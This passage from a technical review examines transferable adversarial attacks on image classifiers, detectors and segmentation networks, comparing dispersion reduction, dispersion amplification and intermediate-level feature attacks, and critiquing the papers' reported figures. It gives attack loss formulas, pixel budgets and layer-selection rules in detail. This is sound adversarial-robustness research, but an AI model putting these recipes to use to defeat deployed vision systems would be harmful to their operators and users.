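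YOLOv3 was also the hardest detector to damage. This is clearest in a separate test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, where every target's clean score was 100 by definition. Dispersion reduction lowered YOLOv3's score to between 17 and 21, and every other detector's to below 10. The paper does not explain the difference. YOLOv3's backbone wasn't among the surrogates, but that can't be the whole explanation, because SSD's MobileNet backbone wasn't either. On VOC, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, dispersion reduction lowered SSD to 7.6 mAP, compared with 16.1 for the best label-based attack.

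The attack also worked with surrogates from outside the target's own family. Faster R-CNN has a ResNet-50 backbone, and perturbations from VGG-16 lowered it to 2.5 mAP, almost the same as the 2.3 from ResNet-152. Results were similar for Mask R-CNN, and VGG-16 was a better surrogate than ResNet-152 on RetinaNet. Inception-v3 was clearly the worst of the three surrogates on these detectors. This is good evidence of transfer across task and architecture, at least among convolutional networks.

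None of the targets was a vision transformer or an adversarially trained model, so the experiments leave out the differences in architecture and training that matter most for the broad claim. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) suggests that the choice of backbone matters. It tested attacks on several detectors and segmentation networks, and the perturbations transferred between models with similar architectures, regardless of task. Transfer was less evident between two versions of Faster R-CNN, one with a ResNet-50 backbone and the other with a Swin transformer.

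Lu and colleagues also tested four Google Cloud Vision services on 100 images per task and treated each service's output on the clean image as correct. Perturbations generated with VGG-16 reduced image-labelling accuracy to 23%, compared with 39% for the best label-based attack. They reduced the share of correctly recognised words to 4.1%, compared with 15.9%.

### Giving every attack the same number of steps

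Lu and colleagues' averages overstate the advantage of dispersion reduction, because each baseline's average combines its 20-step and 100-step runs, whereas dispersion reduction always had 100 steps. For detection, they report a mean of 12.8 mAP for dispersion reduction and 16.7 for TI-DIM, the best baseline. For segmentation, the means are 20.0 mIoU for dispersion reduction and 25.9 for DIM.

Averaging only the 100-step runs gives 14.7 mAP for TI-DIM and 23.3 mIoU for DIM. Dispersion reduction's lead over the best baseline then falls from 3.9 to 1.9 points in detection and from 5.9 to 3.3 in segmentation. It left scores 13% lower than the best baseline did in detection and 14% lower in segmentation. The paper's introduction gives these figures as 52% and 31%, well above what even its own averages support.

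The win counts do not have this problem, since each case compares dispersion reduction with the best of all the baseline runs, including the long ones. So the attack had a fairly consistent advantage outside YOLOv3, but a much smaller one than in the headline numbers.

Dispersion reduction had a larger advantage when all the attacks ran for few steps. The supplement has its results on COCO with 20 steps of size 1, for every detector in the table except SSD. The table below compares the mean mAP over those four detectors and three surrogates.

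| Steps | Dispersion reduction | TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|
| 20 small steps | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| 100 steps of size 4 | 9.7 | 11.4 |

Dispersion reduction came close to its full strength within 20 steps, while TI-DIM gained a lot from the longer run. With 20 steps, dispersion reduction beat every baseline on YOLOv3 with all three surrogates.

Lu and colleagues say that 20 steps of their attack did more damage than 500 steps of any baseline. They tested this on four detectors, but not on YOLOv3. When the attack images were made using VGG-16, 20 steps of dispersion reduction lowered YOLOv3 to 21.2 mAP, but 100 steps of MI-FGSM lowered it further, to 19.0.

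In the same test, the damage that label-based attacks did to the detectors did not decline even with 500 steps, so the attacks didn't overfit to the surrogate as they do between classifiers. These attacks are usually run for fewer steps because stopping early can help transfer in classification, but this makes them weak baselines for cross-task experiments.

### Smaller budgets and parts of the feature map

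Halving the budget from 16 to 8 weakened the attack considerably. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and 20 steps, YOLOv3 scored 21.2 mAP on COCO at a budget of 16 and 31.5 at 8. DeepLabv3 scored 20.8 mIoU at 16 and 34.4 at 8. Dispersion reduction was still the strongest attack in five of six comparisons at a budget of 8. The exception was again YOLOv3, this time with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, where PGD did slightly more damage.

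Lu and colleagues also tried reducing the spread within only part of the feature map. One version applied the loss only to the highest 20% of activations. The other applied it to a box half the height and width of the map, placed where activations were strongest, and discarded any perturbation outside the matching area of the image. The figures are for COCO, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and 20 steps.

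| Part of the feature map | YOLOv3 (mAP) | Faster R-CNN (mAP) | DeepLabv3 (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 21.2 | 2.9 | 20.8 |
| Highest 20% of activations | 44.6 | 18.1 | 52.7 |
| Box around the strongest area | 21.6 | 3.2 | 21.3 |

The first version was much weaker. Making the strong activations equal to one another still leaves them well above the weak ones, so the map keeps most of its contrast. This fits the idea that the attack works by removing the difference between places where a filter detects its pattern and places where it doesn't.

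The box attack did nearly as much damage as the full attack while changing about a quarter of the image, probably because the strongest activations tend to lie on the main objects. The result depended on the surrogate, however. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Faster R-CNN scored 15.5 mAP under the box attack and 10.5 under the full-map attack.

Combining the three surrogates hardly helped. The combined attack lowered YOLOv3 to 19.2 mAP on COCO, compared with 19.8 from VGG-16 alone, and it was slightly worse than the best single surrogate on three of the six targets. Lu and colleagues advise against the combination because it takes much more computation for so little gain. If YOLOv3 resisted the attack because of some peculiarity of each surrogate, averaging over them should have helped more.

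### Weaker results on classifiers

Dispersion reduction was much less effective when Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested it against classifiers, as a baseline for their own attack in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*. They ran all the iterative attacks with Lu and colleagues' settings, 100 steps of size 4, but with a budget of 10. The table shows the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers, with VGG-16 as the surrogate. The last column is the mean over seven networks, including VGG-16.

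| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 76.2 | 74.2 |
| Dispersion reduction | 21.0 | 69.2 | 57.3 |
| PGD | 2.5 | 61.1 | 39.1 |
| Self-supervised perturbation | 1.0 | 47.5 | 27.7 |
| DIM | 3.3 | 30.1 | 18.6 |

Self-supervised perturbation, the feature distortion attack from *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, also doesn't use labels. It did far more damage than dispersion reduction and beat PGD, so dispersion reduction's weakness seems to come from its particular loss rather than from attacking features in general.

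A possible reason, suggested by the worked example, is that classification accuracy depends only on which logit is largest. An attack that lowers the correct logit and its rivals together can therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged, but it can make a detector miss objects by pushing their scores below its threshold. Under dispersion reduction, VGG-16 still classified 21% of images correctly, although the attacker had the network's own weights. Zhang and colleagues didn't test detectors, so their results can't show directly whether the same perturbations would have worked better on another task.

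Jia and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with these. In their test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, dispersion reduction on layer conv3.3 of VGG-16 lowered Inception-v3's accuracy to 28.7%, compared with the 69.2% that Zhang and colleagues found. The budget of 16 must account for some of this difference. Adam may account for more of it, which would mean that the attack is sensitive to the choice of optimizer. The 2020 settings have nevertheless become a convention, and *FACL-Attack* (2024) again used them for all its iterative baselines, including dispersion reduction.

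Zhang and colleagues also attacked classifiers that other researchers had trained on different photographs with different labels. Four of the training datasets, including CIFAR-10, consist of small images in broad categories. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, dispersion reduction lowered mean accuracy on these four from 85.4% to 69.3%, a slightly larger drop than with DIM (to 71.6%) or PGD (to 74.2%). Dispersion reduction beat PGD on these datasets with all four surrogates in the study.

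On the other three datasets, which involve distinguishing bird species, car models and aircraft models, dispersion reduction lowered mean accuracy only from 90.9% to 86.3%, while PGD lowered it to 84.3% and DIM to 71.5%. PGD also did more damage than dispersion reduction with two of the other three surrogates. Ordinary attacks on ImageNet labels usually worked better on these tasks, even though the targets all differed from the surrogate in both labels and training data, where a label-free attack should have its clearest advantage.

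## Dispersion amplification, 2021

Haleta, Likhomanov and Sokol (2021) found in *Multitask Adversarial Attack with Dispersion Amplification* that adding contrast to a feature map usually did more damage than removing it. This is unexpected if dispersion reduction works by removing contrast, because an attack that adds contrast ought then to fail.

Haleta and colleagues describe how Avito, an advertising platform, covered the number plates in its car adverts with its own watermark. A competitor copied the adverts, located the watermarks automatically and replaced them. Avito then added a perturbation to its pictures that stopped the competitor's software from finding the plates. Avito had only one detector to defeat, but Haleta and colleagues wanted an attack that would also work against systems that combine several models.

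### The loss

The attack minimises

l(x) = η · Std(Fₖ(x₀)) − Std(Fₖ(x))

where x₀ is the clean image and x the attacked one. Haleta and colleagues set η to 2 and describe it as the factor by which the spread should grow. In the published formula, however, η has no effect on the attack. The first term does not depend on x, so it vanishes from the gradient. It would matter if the program stopped once the spread had doubled, for example, but the formula has no such condition. Haleta and colleagues nevertheless report that 2 worked best on a small subset of their data, so their code may differ from the formula.

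The remaining gradient is the negative of the dispersion reduction gradient. If both attacks start from the same clean image and target the same layer, their first steps move every pixel in opposite directions.

This is hard to reconcile with the linear argument that Lu and colleagues gave for dispersion reduction. If lowering the dispersion lowers the correct class's logit, raising the dispersion should raise that logit.

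In the earlier example with activations (4, 2, 0), doubling the spread gives (6, 2, −2). The correct class's logit rises from 4 to 8 and the logit of the rival with a bias from 3.5 to 5.5, so the correct class's lead grows from 0.5 to 2.5. A uniform increase in spread would make this classifier more confident in the right answer. Any damage from amplification must come from something the linear argument leaves out, such as uneven changes across the feature map or the nonlinear layers that follow.

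### Results across tasks

The experiments used a budget of 16, as did those of Lu and colleagues. For the tests across tasks, Haleta and colleagues ran 200 steps on an ImageNet classifier, attacking a layer at about 45% of the network's depth, chosen after a sweep over layers. They tested detection on Fast R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and YOLOv3, and segmentation on R-CNN and DeepLabv3, all with COCO images. They measured detection and segmentation by mAP, and classification by accuracy on ImageNet.

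Both dispersion attacks did more damage than the three label-based baselines (FGSM, iterative FGSM and the older L-BFGS attack). Amplification beat reduction in most setups, by margins that Haleta and colleagues describe as "from marginal to pretty significant". Their example of a large gain is DeepLabv3, which was also the only segmentation model on which reduction had been beaten in 2020.

In the remaining setups, reduction did at least as well, so the paper's conclusion that amplification outperforms all the other attacks is too strong. Its introduction claims an advantage over reduction only "for some tasks".

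The comparison with reduction seems reasonably fair, although Haleta and colleagues chose the layer and number of steps by testing amplification. In VGG-16, 45% of the depth falls at about the sixth or seventh of the 13 convolutions, and Lu and colleagues attacked the seventh. The 200 steps are also more than reduction needs.

The label-based baselines were much weaker than those of 2020, because Haleta and colleagues left out MI-FGSM, DIM and TI-DIM. Their results are better evidence about the two directions of change than about feature attacks in general. They also tested only convolutional networks, none of them adversarially trained.

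### The argument from correlated channels

Haleta and colleagues attribute amplification's advantage to the relationships between channels. Research on pruning, which shrinks networks by removing unneeded parts, has found that many channels nearly duplicate others. Other pairs are negatively correlated, so one tends to be high where the other is low.

Dispersion reduction has to bring all these activations to a single value. Haleta and colleagues argue that this is hard when channels are negatively correlated, because their activations normally move in opposite directions. Amplification only has to push them further in those directions, so it can distort the features more with the same perturbation budget. They think this is why it transfers better.

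Haleta and colleagues' evidence is a plot of the correlations between channels in one layer of MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, at about 40% of its depth. The plot shows that the layer has negatively correlated channels, but not that they hinder dispersion reduction. The paper also doesn't report how far each attack moved the features.

The argument has a gap even in theory, because a large reduction in spread can leave the relationship between channels unchanged. Suppose that at two positions one channel has activations (4, 0) and another has (0, 4), a perfect negative correlation. Changing them to (3, 1) and (1, 3) halves the spread but leaves the correlation at −1. If the two filters respond in opposite ways to the same pattern, weakening that pattern in the image may move both channels towards the mean at once.

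Simple algebra gives another reason why pushing apart is easier, and it does not depend on negative correlations. Let u be the list of the clean activations' deviations from their mean, and let v be the change that the attack makes to those deviations. The sum of squared deviations after the attack is

‖u + v‖² = ‖u‖² + 2u·v + ‖v‖²

The last term, ‖v‖², is never negative, so it always helps amplification and hinders reduction. Suppose that ‖u‖² is 100, ‖v‖² is 16 and u·v is 20. The sum rises from 100 to 156, and the standard deviation rises by 25%. If the attacker reverses the perturbation and the features respond in proportion, u·v becomes −20. The sum then falls from 100 to 76, and the standard deviation falls by only 13%.

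The same term, ‖v‖², connects amplification to NRDM, because it is the squared distance that NRDM maximises, apart from any shift in the mean. Amplification therefore rewards large changes of almost any kind, especially those that exaggerate the existing pattern. Reduction penalises large changes unless they cancel that pattern. Its endpoint is a completely flat map, which moves the deviations by exactly ‖u‖, while amplification has no such endpoint and can continue up to the limit of the pixel budget.

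Applying both losses to selected groups of channels could separate these explanations, but Haleta and colleagues did not run this test. If negative correlations are the obstacle, reduction should work as well as amplification on groups whose channels are all positively correlated. If the squared term is responsible, amplification should still work better on those groups.

### Lost information or unfamiliar features

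Dispersion amplification succeeds while increasing a feature map's contrast, so an attack doesn't need to remove contrast to make later layers fail. The contrast explanation attributes that failure to a flattened map that no longer carries useful information. If amplification doubled every deviation from the mean, no information would be lost, because halving the deviations would restore the clean map. Real amplification is less uniform and may well destroy some information.

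Haleta and colleagues suggest instead that the attacked features fall outside the range that later layers received in training, so those layers can't produce meaningful output from them. The normalisation layers in many convolutional networks would not correct this. They rescale activations using averages fixed during training, so an unusually wide spread passes through to the next layer.

This explanation could also cover reduction, because a flat feature map is also unlike anything in the training data. If so, the success of reduction is weaker evidence for the contrast explanation than it first appeared. In the 2020 experiment that seemed to support contrast most directly, reducing the spread of only the highest 20% of activations did much less damage. That may also be because the restricted loss acts on fewer activations and so moves the features less.

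How far the features move seems to matter. *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression* (2022) found that larger distortions in a middle layer were associated with higher success rates on other networks. However, its attacks distort features in directions fitted to the classifier's loss, so it is unclear whether a large change in an arbitrary direction would work as well.

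Training a new head on the attacked features would be a more direct test. If amplification leaves the information in place but in an unfamiliar form, the new head should recover much of the lost accuracy. If reduction erases information, a new head should recover much less. Haleta and colleagues measured only the performance of existing models, so their results can't distinguish the two cases.

Haleta and colleagues report that reduction produces larger patterns in the attacked images, mostly bleak or grey areas that can look like the output of a poor camera. Amplification produces brighter colours and patterns resembling those of DeepDream, a method that changes an image to maximise chosen activations and show what a network has learned to detect. They attribute the resemblance to the loss, since one way to widen the spread of activations is to make some of them very large. This suggests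 that amplification adds false evidence of patterns to the image, while reduction weakens the evidence already there.

Reduction also changed the image slightly less than amplification did in every experiment, as measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). This contradicts a claim in the paper's introduction that amplification sometimes also produces smaller perturbations. PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE is the mean squared change in pixel value. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If every pixel moves by the full 16 units, PSNR is about 24 decibels.

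### Networks trained from scratch

Haleta and colleagues limit their claim to targets with general-purpose backbones, usually pretrained on ImageNet. They expect a shallow network trained from scratch for a narrow task to learn features specific to that task and its data, which a perturbation generated using an ImageNet classifier might not disturb. They cite *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (Barni, Kallas and colleagues, 2018) as evidence.

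Barni and colleagues trained networks to detect whether a photograph had been resized or passed through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. They used two architectures, one with three convolutional layers and one with nine. The training photographs came from two collections, RAISE and VISION. The table shows how often an iterative FGSM attack that fooled the surrogate also fooled the target. The column headings give the average of the largest pixel change, on a scale of 0 to 255.

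| Difference between surrogate and target | Median filter, 0.3 | Median filter, 2.5 | Resizing, 0.3 | Resizing, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, RAISE to VISION | 4% | 84.5% | 4.9% | 69.2% |
| Data, VISION to RAISE | 7% | 94.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Architecture | 18.1% | 82.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Data and architecture | 0.8% | 79.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A second attack, which changes only a few pixels by large amounts, almost never transferred. Barni and colleagues concluded that attacks on forensic networks generally don't transfer, and Haleta and colleagues repeat that transfer was low in every setting. But the stronger FGSM attack on the median-filter detectors transferred at least 79% of the time, even when both the data and the architecture differed.

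These perturbations were also far smaller than the budget of 16 that Haleta and colleagues used, and each attack stopped as soon as it fooled the surrogate. In *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) continued each attack until the surrogate's wrong answer led by a set margin. For resizing, PGD then transferred from the three-layer network to the nine-layer one on 84.0% of images, up from 0.4%. The PSNR was 35.5 decibels, which is still a smaller overall change than a perturbation that uses the full budget of 16.

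When both the data and the architecture differed, the best attack that Li and colleagues tried on the resizing detectors still reached only 40%. The networks' training does seem to matter, then, but less than the 2018 results suggested. All of these attacks used labels, so they don't show whether dispersion amplification would transfer to forensic networks.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) later separated the effects of architecture, pretraining and task data more carefully in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images, and ran two label-based attacks with a budget of 8. The next table shows how many percentage points each property added to the success rate on the target when the source and target detectors shared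 it, with the other properties held fixed.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same task data | 3.2 | 19.0 |

The benefit of shared pretraining supports Haleta and colleagues' reasoning, but it also makes their condition more demanding. Both kinds of pretraining in this study, on ImageNet and on face recognition, used large datasets, so a target can have a well-trained backbone and still be a poor match for the surrogate.

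The average success rate was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the other attack, but averages over surrogates can make a target look safer than it is. Mamede and colleagues also counted how many images could fool a target if the best surrogate and attack were chosen for each image. The figure was 64.5%, even after they excluded surrogates with the target's backbone or its complete set of manipulated training images. An attacker would need feedback from the target to choose that well, and attackers get no feedback in the setting that Lu and colleagues described.

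## Which layer to attack: sweeps over network depth

Most of the feature-distortion attacks described so far target a layer near the middle of the network. Several groups have tested that choice by attacking one layer at a time and comparing the damage. The best layer depends on the surrogate's architecture and the loss, and the layer where an attack does the most damage to the surrogate is usually not the one where it transfers best to other models.

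### Middle layers in the dispersion attacks

Lu and colleagues ran dispersion reduction on different convolutional layers of VGG-16. The images came from PASCAL VOC, and the targets were YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN, DeepLabv3 and FCN. Attacks on the middle layers lowered mAP and mIoU more than attacks near the input or the output. The standard deviation of the activations also fell furthest in the middle layers.

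Lu and colleagues infer that the pixel budget prevents the attack from reducing the spread much in the first layers. For example, black and white pixels at an edge differ by 255, and changing each by 16 reduces the difference only to 223. Near the output, the spread is already fairly small, so the attack can't reduce it much further. They suggest that an attacker can find a good layer by looking for the largest fall in standard deviation.

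The size of that fall is a doubtful guide to which layer to attack, because it depends on the scale of the layer's activations. Multiplying the weights and biases of one VGG-16 layer by ten and dividing the weights of the next layer by ten would leave the network's outputs exactly the same. The rescaled layer would show a fall ten times as large under the same perturbation, but attacking it would work no better. Measuring the fall as a percentage of the clean value would avoid this problem.

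The sweep also covered only VGG-16, although it guided the choice of layer for all three surrogates.

In *Multitask Adversarial Attack with Dispersion Amplification*, Haleta and colleagues attacked every convolutional layer of four networks (VGG-16, ResNet-101, MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3). Each network served in turn as the surrogate, with the others as targets. They measured classification accuracy on ImageNet. Damage to the surrogate tended to grow with the depth of the attacked layer, while transfer to the targets rose up to the middle layers and then fell.

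Haleta and colleagues reason that a small perturbation of deep features can fool the surrogate because these features strongly influence the prediction, but that they differ between architectures. Middle-layer features are complex enough to matter and general enough that different architectures share them.

VGG-16 had a clear peak about halfway through the network. In the other three networks, the results fluctuated from layer to layer, so the best layer was hard to identify. Haleta and colleagues suggest that these networks progress from simple to complex features in a less orderly way. ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2 have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. This lets signals bypass blocks, so each network behaves partly like a collection of networks of different depths. Inception-v3 runs filters of several sizes side by side, which mixes small-scale and large-scale features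 at the same depth.

They did not test these explanations. A simpler possibility is that attacking one convolution in these networks reaches only some of the features at that depth, because the rest pass through a skip connection or a parallel branch. Attacking the outputs of whole blocks would avoid this. It is also unclear which network each curve describes. According to the caption, each plot shows one target, with a line for each surrogate, but the explanation makes sense only if each plot shows one surrogate.

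### Generality against strength

The trade-off behind this pattern can be stated exactly. For a fixed loss, budget and number of steps, let S(k) be the damage to the surrogate from attacking layer k, and let T(k) be the damage to another network. The ratio r(k) = T(k) / S(k) measures how much of the damage transfers. Moving one layer deeper then changes transfer by

T(k+1) / T(k) = [S(k+1) / S(k)] · [r(k+1) / r(k)]

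If the next layer raises the damage to the surrogate from 80% to 88% but lowers r from 0.75 to 0.60, the attack becomes 10% stronger and 20% less general, so transfer falls from 60% to 52.8%. The best layer for transfer is the last one before the loss of generality outweighs the gain in strength.

This layer can differ between targets, since r depends on the target as well as the surrogate. Haleta and colleagues ran their sweep only on classifiers, and r might start to fall at a different depth for detectors and segmentation networks.

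### Class information in the features

In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues suggest that earlier layers build features suited to the data and later layers make those features specific to one model.

To find where this change happens, they trained small auxiliary classifiers on the feature maps of many layers, keeping the main network fixed. Each one estimates p(c | Fₖ(x)), the probability that layer k's features come from an image of class c.

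Their feature distribution attack tries to make the target give a particular wrong label t. (It is unrelated to the Feature Disruptive Attack, although both have the abbreviation FDA.) The most successful version maximises

p(t | Fₖ(x′)) + η · ‖Fₖ(x′) − Fₖ(x)‖ / ‖Fₖ(x)‖

The probability term makes the features resemble those of class t, the distance term moves them away from the clean features, and η sets the balance between the two. The next table shows the best layer for each surrogate with a budget of 16 and ten steps, and the average share of images that the other networks then assigned to class t. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

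| Surrogate | Best layer | Assigned to class t |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | End of the third of four blocks | 34% |
| ResNet-50 | Fifth block in the third of four groups | 18% |
| VGG-19 | Fourteenth of 16 convolutions | 2.3% |

All three layers are roughly three-quarters of the way through their networks, well past the middle layer that worked for dispersion reduction. The difference probably comes from the aim of the attack. To make a network label a bulldog as a fire truck, the attacker needs a layer whose features distinguish classes, but damaging a detector doesn't require such a layer. Attacks on early layers caused many misclassifications but rarely produced the target class t.

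Inkawhich and colleagues tracked the effect through each network with a measure they call layerwise disruption:

disruption at layer k = p(t | Fₖ(x′)) − p(t | Fₖ(x))

A label-based attack on the output caused its largest disruption in the last layers of the surrogate, but that disruption did not necessarily carry over to the last layers of the target. Attacks on early layers mostly disrupted early layers. Attacks on the best layers strongly disrupted both networks at every depth.

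The auxiliary classifiers also support the idea that features change from general to specific with depth. Classifiers on early layers made predictions that had little in common with the network's final output, while those on late layers agreed closely with it. In each network, agreement began to rise sharply just after the best layer for transfer.

VGG-19 was by far the worst surrogate, which is surprising because the similar VGG-16 did well against detectors. Perturbations from VGG-19 disrupted any layer of a target by at most about 40% on average, compared with about 80% for the other two surrogates. VGG-19's features also separated the classes less clearly, so an image pushed towards one class might resemble several.

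These findings don't contradict the cross-task results. Disruption measures movement towards one chosen class, t, so an attack that ruined the features without making them resemble t would score close to zero. Against ResNet-50, the VGG-19 attack beat the best baseline by 15 points on plain misclassification, but by only 2 points on assignments to t.

The sweep also left out VGG-19's first eight convolutions because perturbing them had little effect on classification. Those layers include the counterpart of conv3.3, the VGG-16 layer used for both NRDM and dispersion reduction.

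In another experiment, the attack maximised only the distance term and ignored class information, so it needed no labels. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and VGG-19 as the target, this worked slightly better than the versions that used the image's class. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the version that combined class information with distance did better. So even at layers rich in class information, an attack doesn't always need that information to cause errors.

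### Several layers and the output

*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) extended the feature distribution attack to several layers. It sums the earlier objective over a set of layers with equal weights. An optional term, the surrogate's ordinary classification loss for class t, brings in the output layer.

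They started with the best single layer, then repeatedly added whichever layer helped most, up to five in total. The table shows results for VGG-16, a target they did not use to choose the layers. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of images misclassified and the second is the percentage assigned to class t.

| Attack | From ResNet-50 | From DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM towards class t | 48.7 / 1.5 | 49.6 / 1.3 |
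| One layer | 86.6 / 13.6 | 90.6 / 20.6 |
| Five layers | 92.7 / 31.0 | 93.4 / 44.4 |
| One layer and the output | 80.9 / 24.9 | 87.8 / 32.7 |
| Five layers and the output | 88.8 / 43.5 | 92.1 / 48.0 |

Using more layers improved both measures. Adding the output loss produced more assignments to class t but fewer misclassifications overall. Without the output loss, the features resembled class t through the middle of both networks, but the resemblance dropped sharply in the last few layers. Adding the loss strengthened the resemblance in those layers.

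The output loss weakened the attack when the target had different labels from the surrogate. In one test, the surrogate was a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the target was a DenseNet-121 trained on a subset of the images with 15 broader labels. The five-layer attack made the target misclassify 59.2% of images and assign 45.5% to class t. Adding the output loss reduced these figures to 48.8% and 36.3%. Inkawhich and colleagues think the two networks' class boundaries differed too much for the surrogate's output to be a useful guide.

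This supports attacking internal features when the target's task is unknown. However, both networks classified photographs from the same collection, so the change of task was much smaller than a move to detection or segmentation would be.

Wang and colleagues also found in their 2026 benchmark that other attacks aimed at a chosen class consistently transferred better when they changed intermediate features rather than the output logits.

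### Enlarging a direction that already works

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, combined a label-based attack with a feature loss. Their method has two stages:

1. Run a label-based attack to get an image x′, and record how it changed layer k: v = Fₖ(x′) − Fₖ(x).
2. Start again from the clean image and look for an image x″, within the same budget, that maximises v · (Fₖ(x″) − Fₖ(x)).

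This dot product grows when the features move further and when their movement aligns better with v, while NRDM rewards movement in any direction. Huang and colleagues reason that label-based perturbations transfer much better than random noise, so their direction must be a useful hint even if it isn't the best one. Moving further in that direction in feature space doesn't necessarily make the change to the image more visible.

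On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, 20 steps of iterative FGSM lowered the accuracy of three other networks to between 44.4% and 58.6%. Ten steps of iterative FGSM followed by ten of the new attack lowered their accuracy to between 27.5% and 35.8%.

As in the dispersion sweep, the choice of layer involved a trade-off between transfer and success against the surrogate. Attacking the layer that gave the best transfer left the surrogate with 7.6% accuracy, which is worse for the attacker than the 3.3% from iterative FGSM alone. Attacking the next layer in the sweep lowered the surrogate's accuracy to 1.8% but transferred less well.

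The best layer to attack in ResNet-18 was at the end of the third of its four groups of blocks. In DenseNet-121, it was just after the third of four blocks, almost exactly where the feature distribution attack worked best. The two attacks used different losses and datasets, so their agreement is good evidence that the best position depends partly on the architecture.

Huang and colleagues attribute the peak to three effects:

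- **Better direction.** In deeper layers, v points closer to the direction that fools many networks at once. When Huang and colleagues took v from a perturbation that fooled all four of their networks, the attack improved most in the early layers, where the original v was a poor guide.
- **Fewer nonlinear steps.** Less processing remains between a deep layer and the output, so moving the features along a straight line is more likely to cross the boundary between classes.
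- **Too close a fit to the surrogate.** At the very end, the surrogate's boundary is exactly straight, but the boundary that most networks would agree on probably isn't. Perturbations that suit the surrogate then transfer less well.

To test the last effect, they added three layers near the end of ResNet-18. Transfer fell more slowly in the final layers when the added layers included nonlinear activation functions. This result fits the explanation, but it comes from only one test on a small network.

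Later versions changed how the attack uses the direction. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) replaced the single direction v with a range of feature changes. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found a weakness in the dot product, which can be large even when the features have drifted away from v, if they have moved far enough.

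They tested the effect of drift on two VGG-19 networks with identical early layers. When two perturbations had similar dot products, the one that drifted further from v did less damage to the target. Even a small drift, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, made the attack weaker than a smaller change exactly along v. The distance features move is therefore not enough to predict an attack's damage.

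Their own method avoids the problem by working in one stage. If h is the part of the network up to the attacked layer and g is the rest, it maximises

J( g( h(x) + [h(x′) − h(x)] / γ ), y )

where J is the ordinary classification loss. At each step, the attack shrinks the change in the features by a factor of γ before computing the loss. It can succeed only by finding a perturbation that does harm even at a fraction of its strength. The real image then carries the full perturbation. On ImageNet, shrinking by a factor of 10 worked best among the values tested.

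With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 8, this method fooled 13 other networks on 57.1% of images on average. The strongest earlier version of the intermediate-level attack reached 47.0%, and MI-FGSM reached 28.6%. The new method fooled four vision transformers on only 20% to 27% of images. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it reached 11.4%, compared with 9.1% for plain iterative FGSM.

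The choice of layer mattered surprisingly little. Attacking any of the first eleven positions in ResNet-50, starting with the first layer, gave an average success rate above 53%. This may be because the loss always comes from the output, and the layer determines only where the shrinking happens. If so, a sharp peak in success at the middle layers comes partly from using a loss that depends on only one layer.

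### Choosing a layer without seeing the target

Huang and colleagues developed a way to choose the layer from the surrogate alone. The attacker runs the intermediate-level attack on each candidate layer in turn. At every layer j of the surrogate, the attacker then compares the new change in the features with the change from the original label-based attack:

‖Fⱼ(x″) − Fⱼ(x)‖ / ‖Fⱼ(x′) − Fⱼ(x)‖

For some candidates, this ratio peaks when plotted against depth, and the rule is to choose the latest candidate with a peak. A peak means that the attack moved the features further than the label-based attack had.

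With iterative FGSM as the starting attack, the rule picked the best layer for all targets when the surrogate was ResNet-18. When the surrogate was GoogLeNet, an ancestor of Inception-v3, the rule picked a late layer that did at most 1.3 percentage points worse than a much earlier one. This near tie between distant layers resembles the blurred peak that Haleta and colleagues reported for Inception-v3.

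Researchers can also choose a layer by testing attacks on a second network. Inkawhich and colleagues chose layers for ResNet-50 by attacking DenseNet-121, then used the same layers against every other target. They relied on earlier evidence that the best layer for a surrogate stays the same when the target changes. Others reuse a known layer, as Nakka and Alahi (2025) did with VGG-16 in *NAT*.

Most of this evidence comes from normally trained convolutional classifiers. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) compared layers of Inception-v3 and found that success increased with depth against both normally and adversarially trained targets, but began to fall slightly against the adversarially trained ones past Conv4a, a layer before the first Inception block. An attacker who chooses a layer by testing on a normally trained model could therefore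 pick one that is too deep for a defended target, though the loss in success seems small.

### Layer sweeps on transformers

The middle layers don't have the same advantage in sweeps over transformers. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested attacks on a small version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, with one head for classification and another for segmentation. The perturbations had a PSNR of 40 decibels, which means a pixel value typically changed by about 2.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. Attacking the last layer worked best, and attacking the middle layers worked worst.

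The last layer's advantage is unsurprising, because both heads take its output as input. The attacker also had the backbone, so these results correspond to S, the damage to the surrogate, and not to transfer. In the convolutional networks S tended to rise with depth, whereas here it was lowest in the middle, which the paper does not explain.

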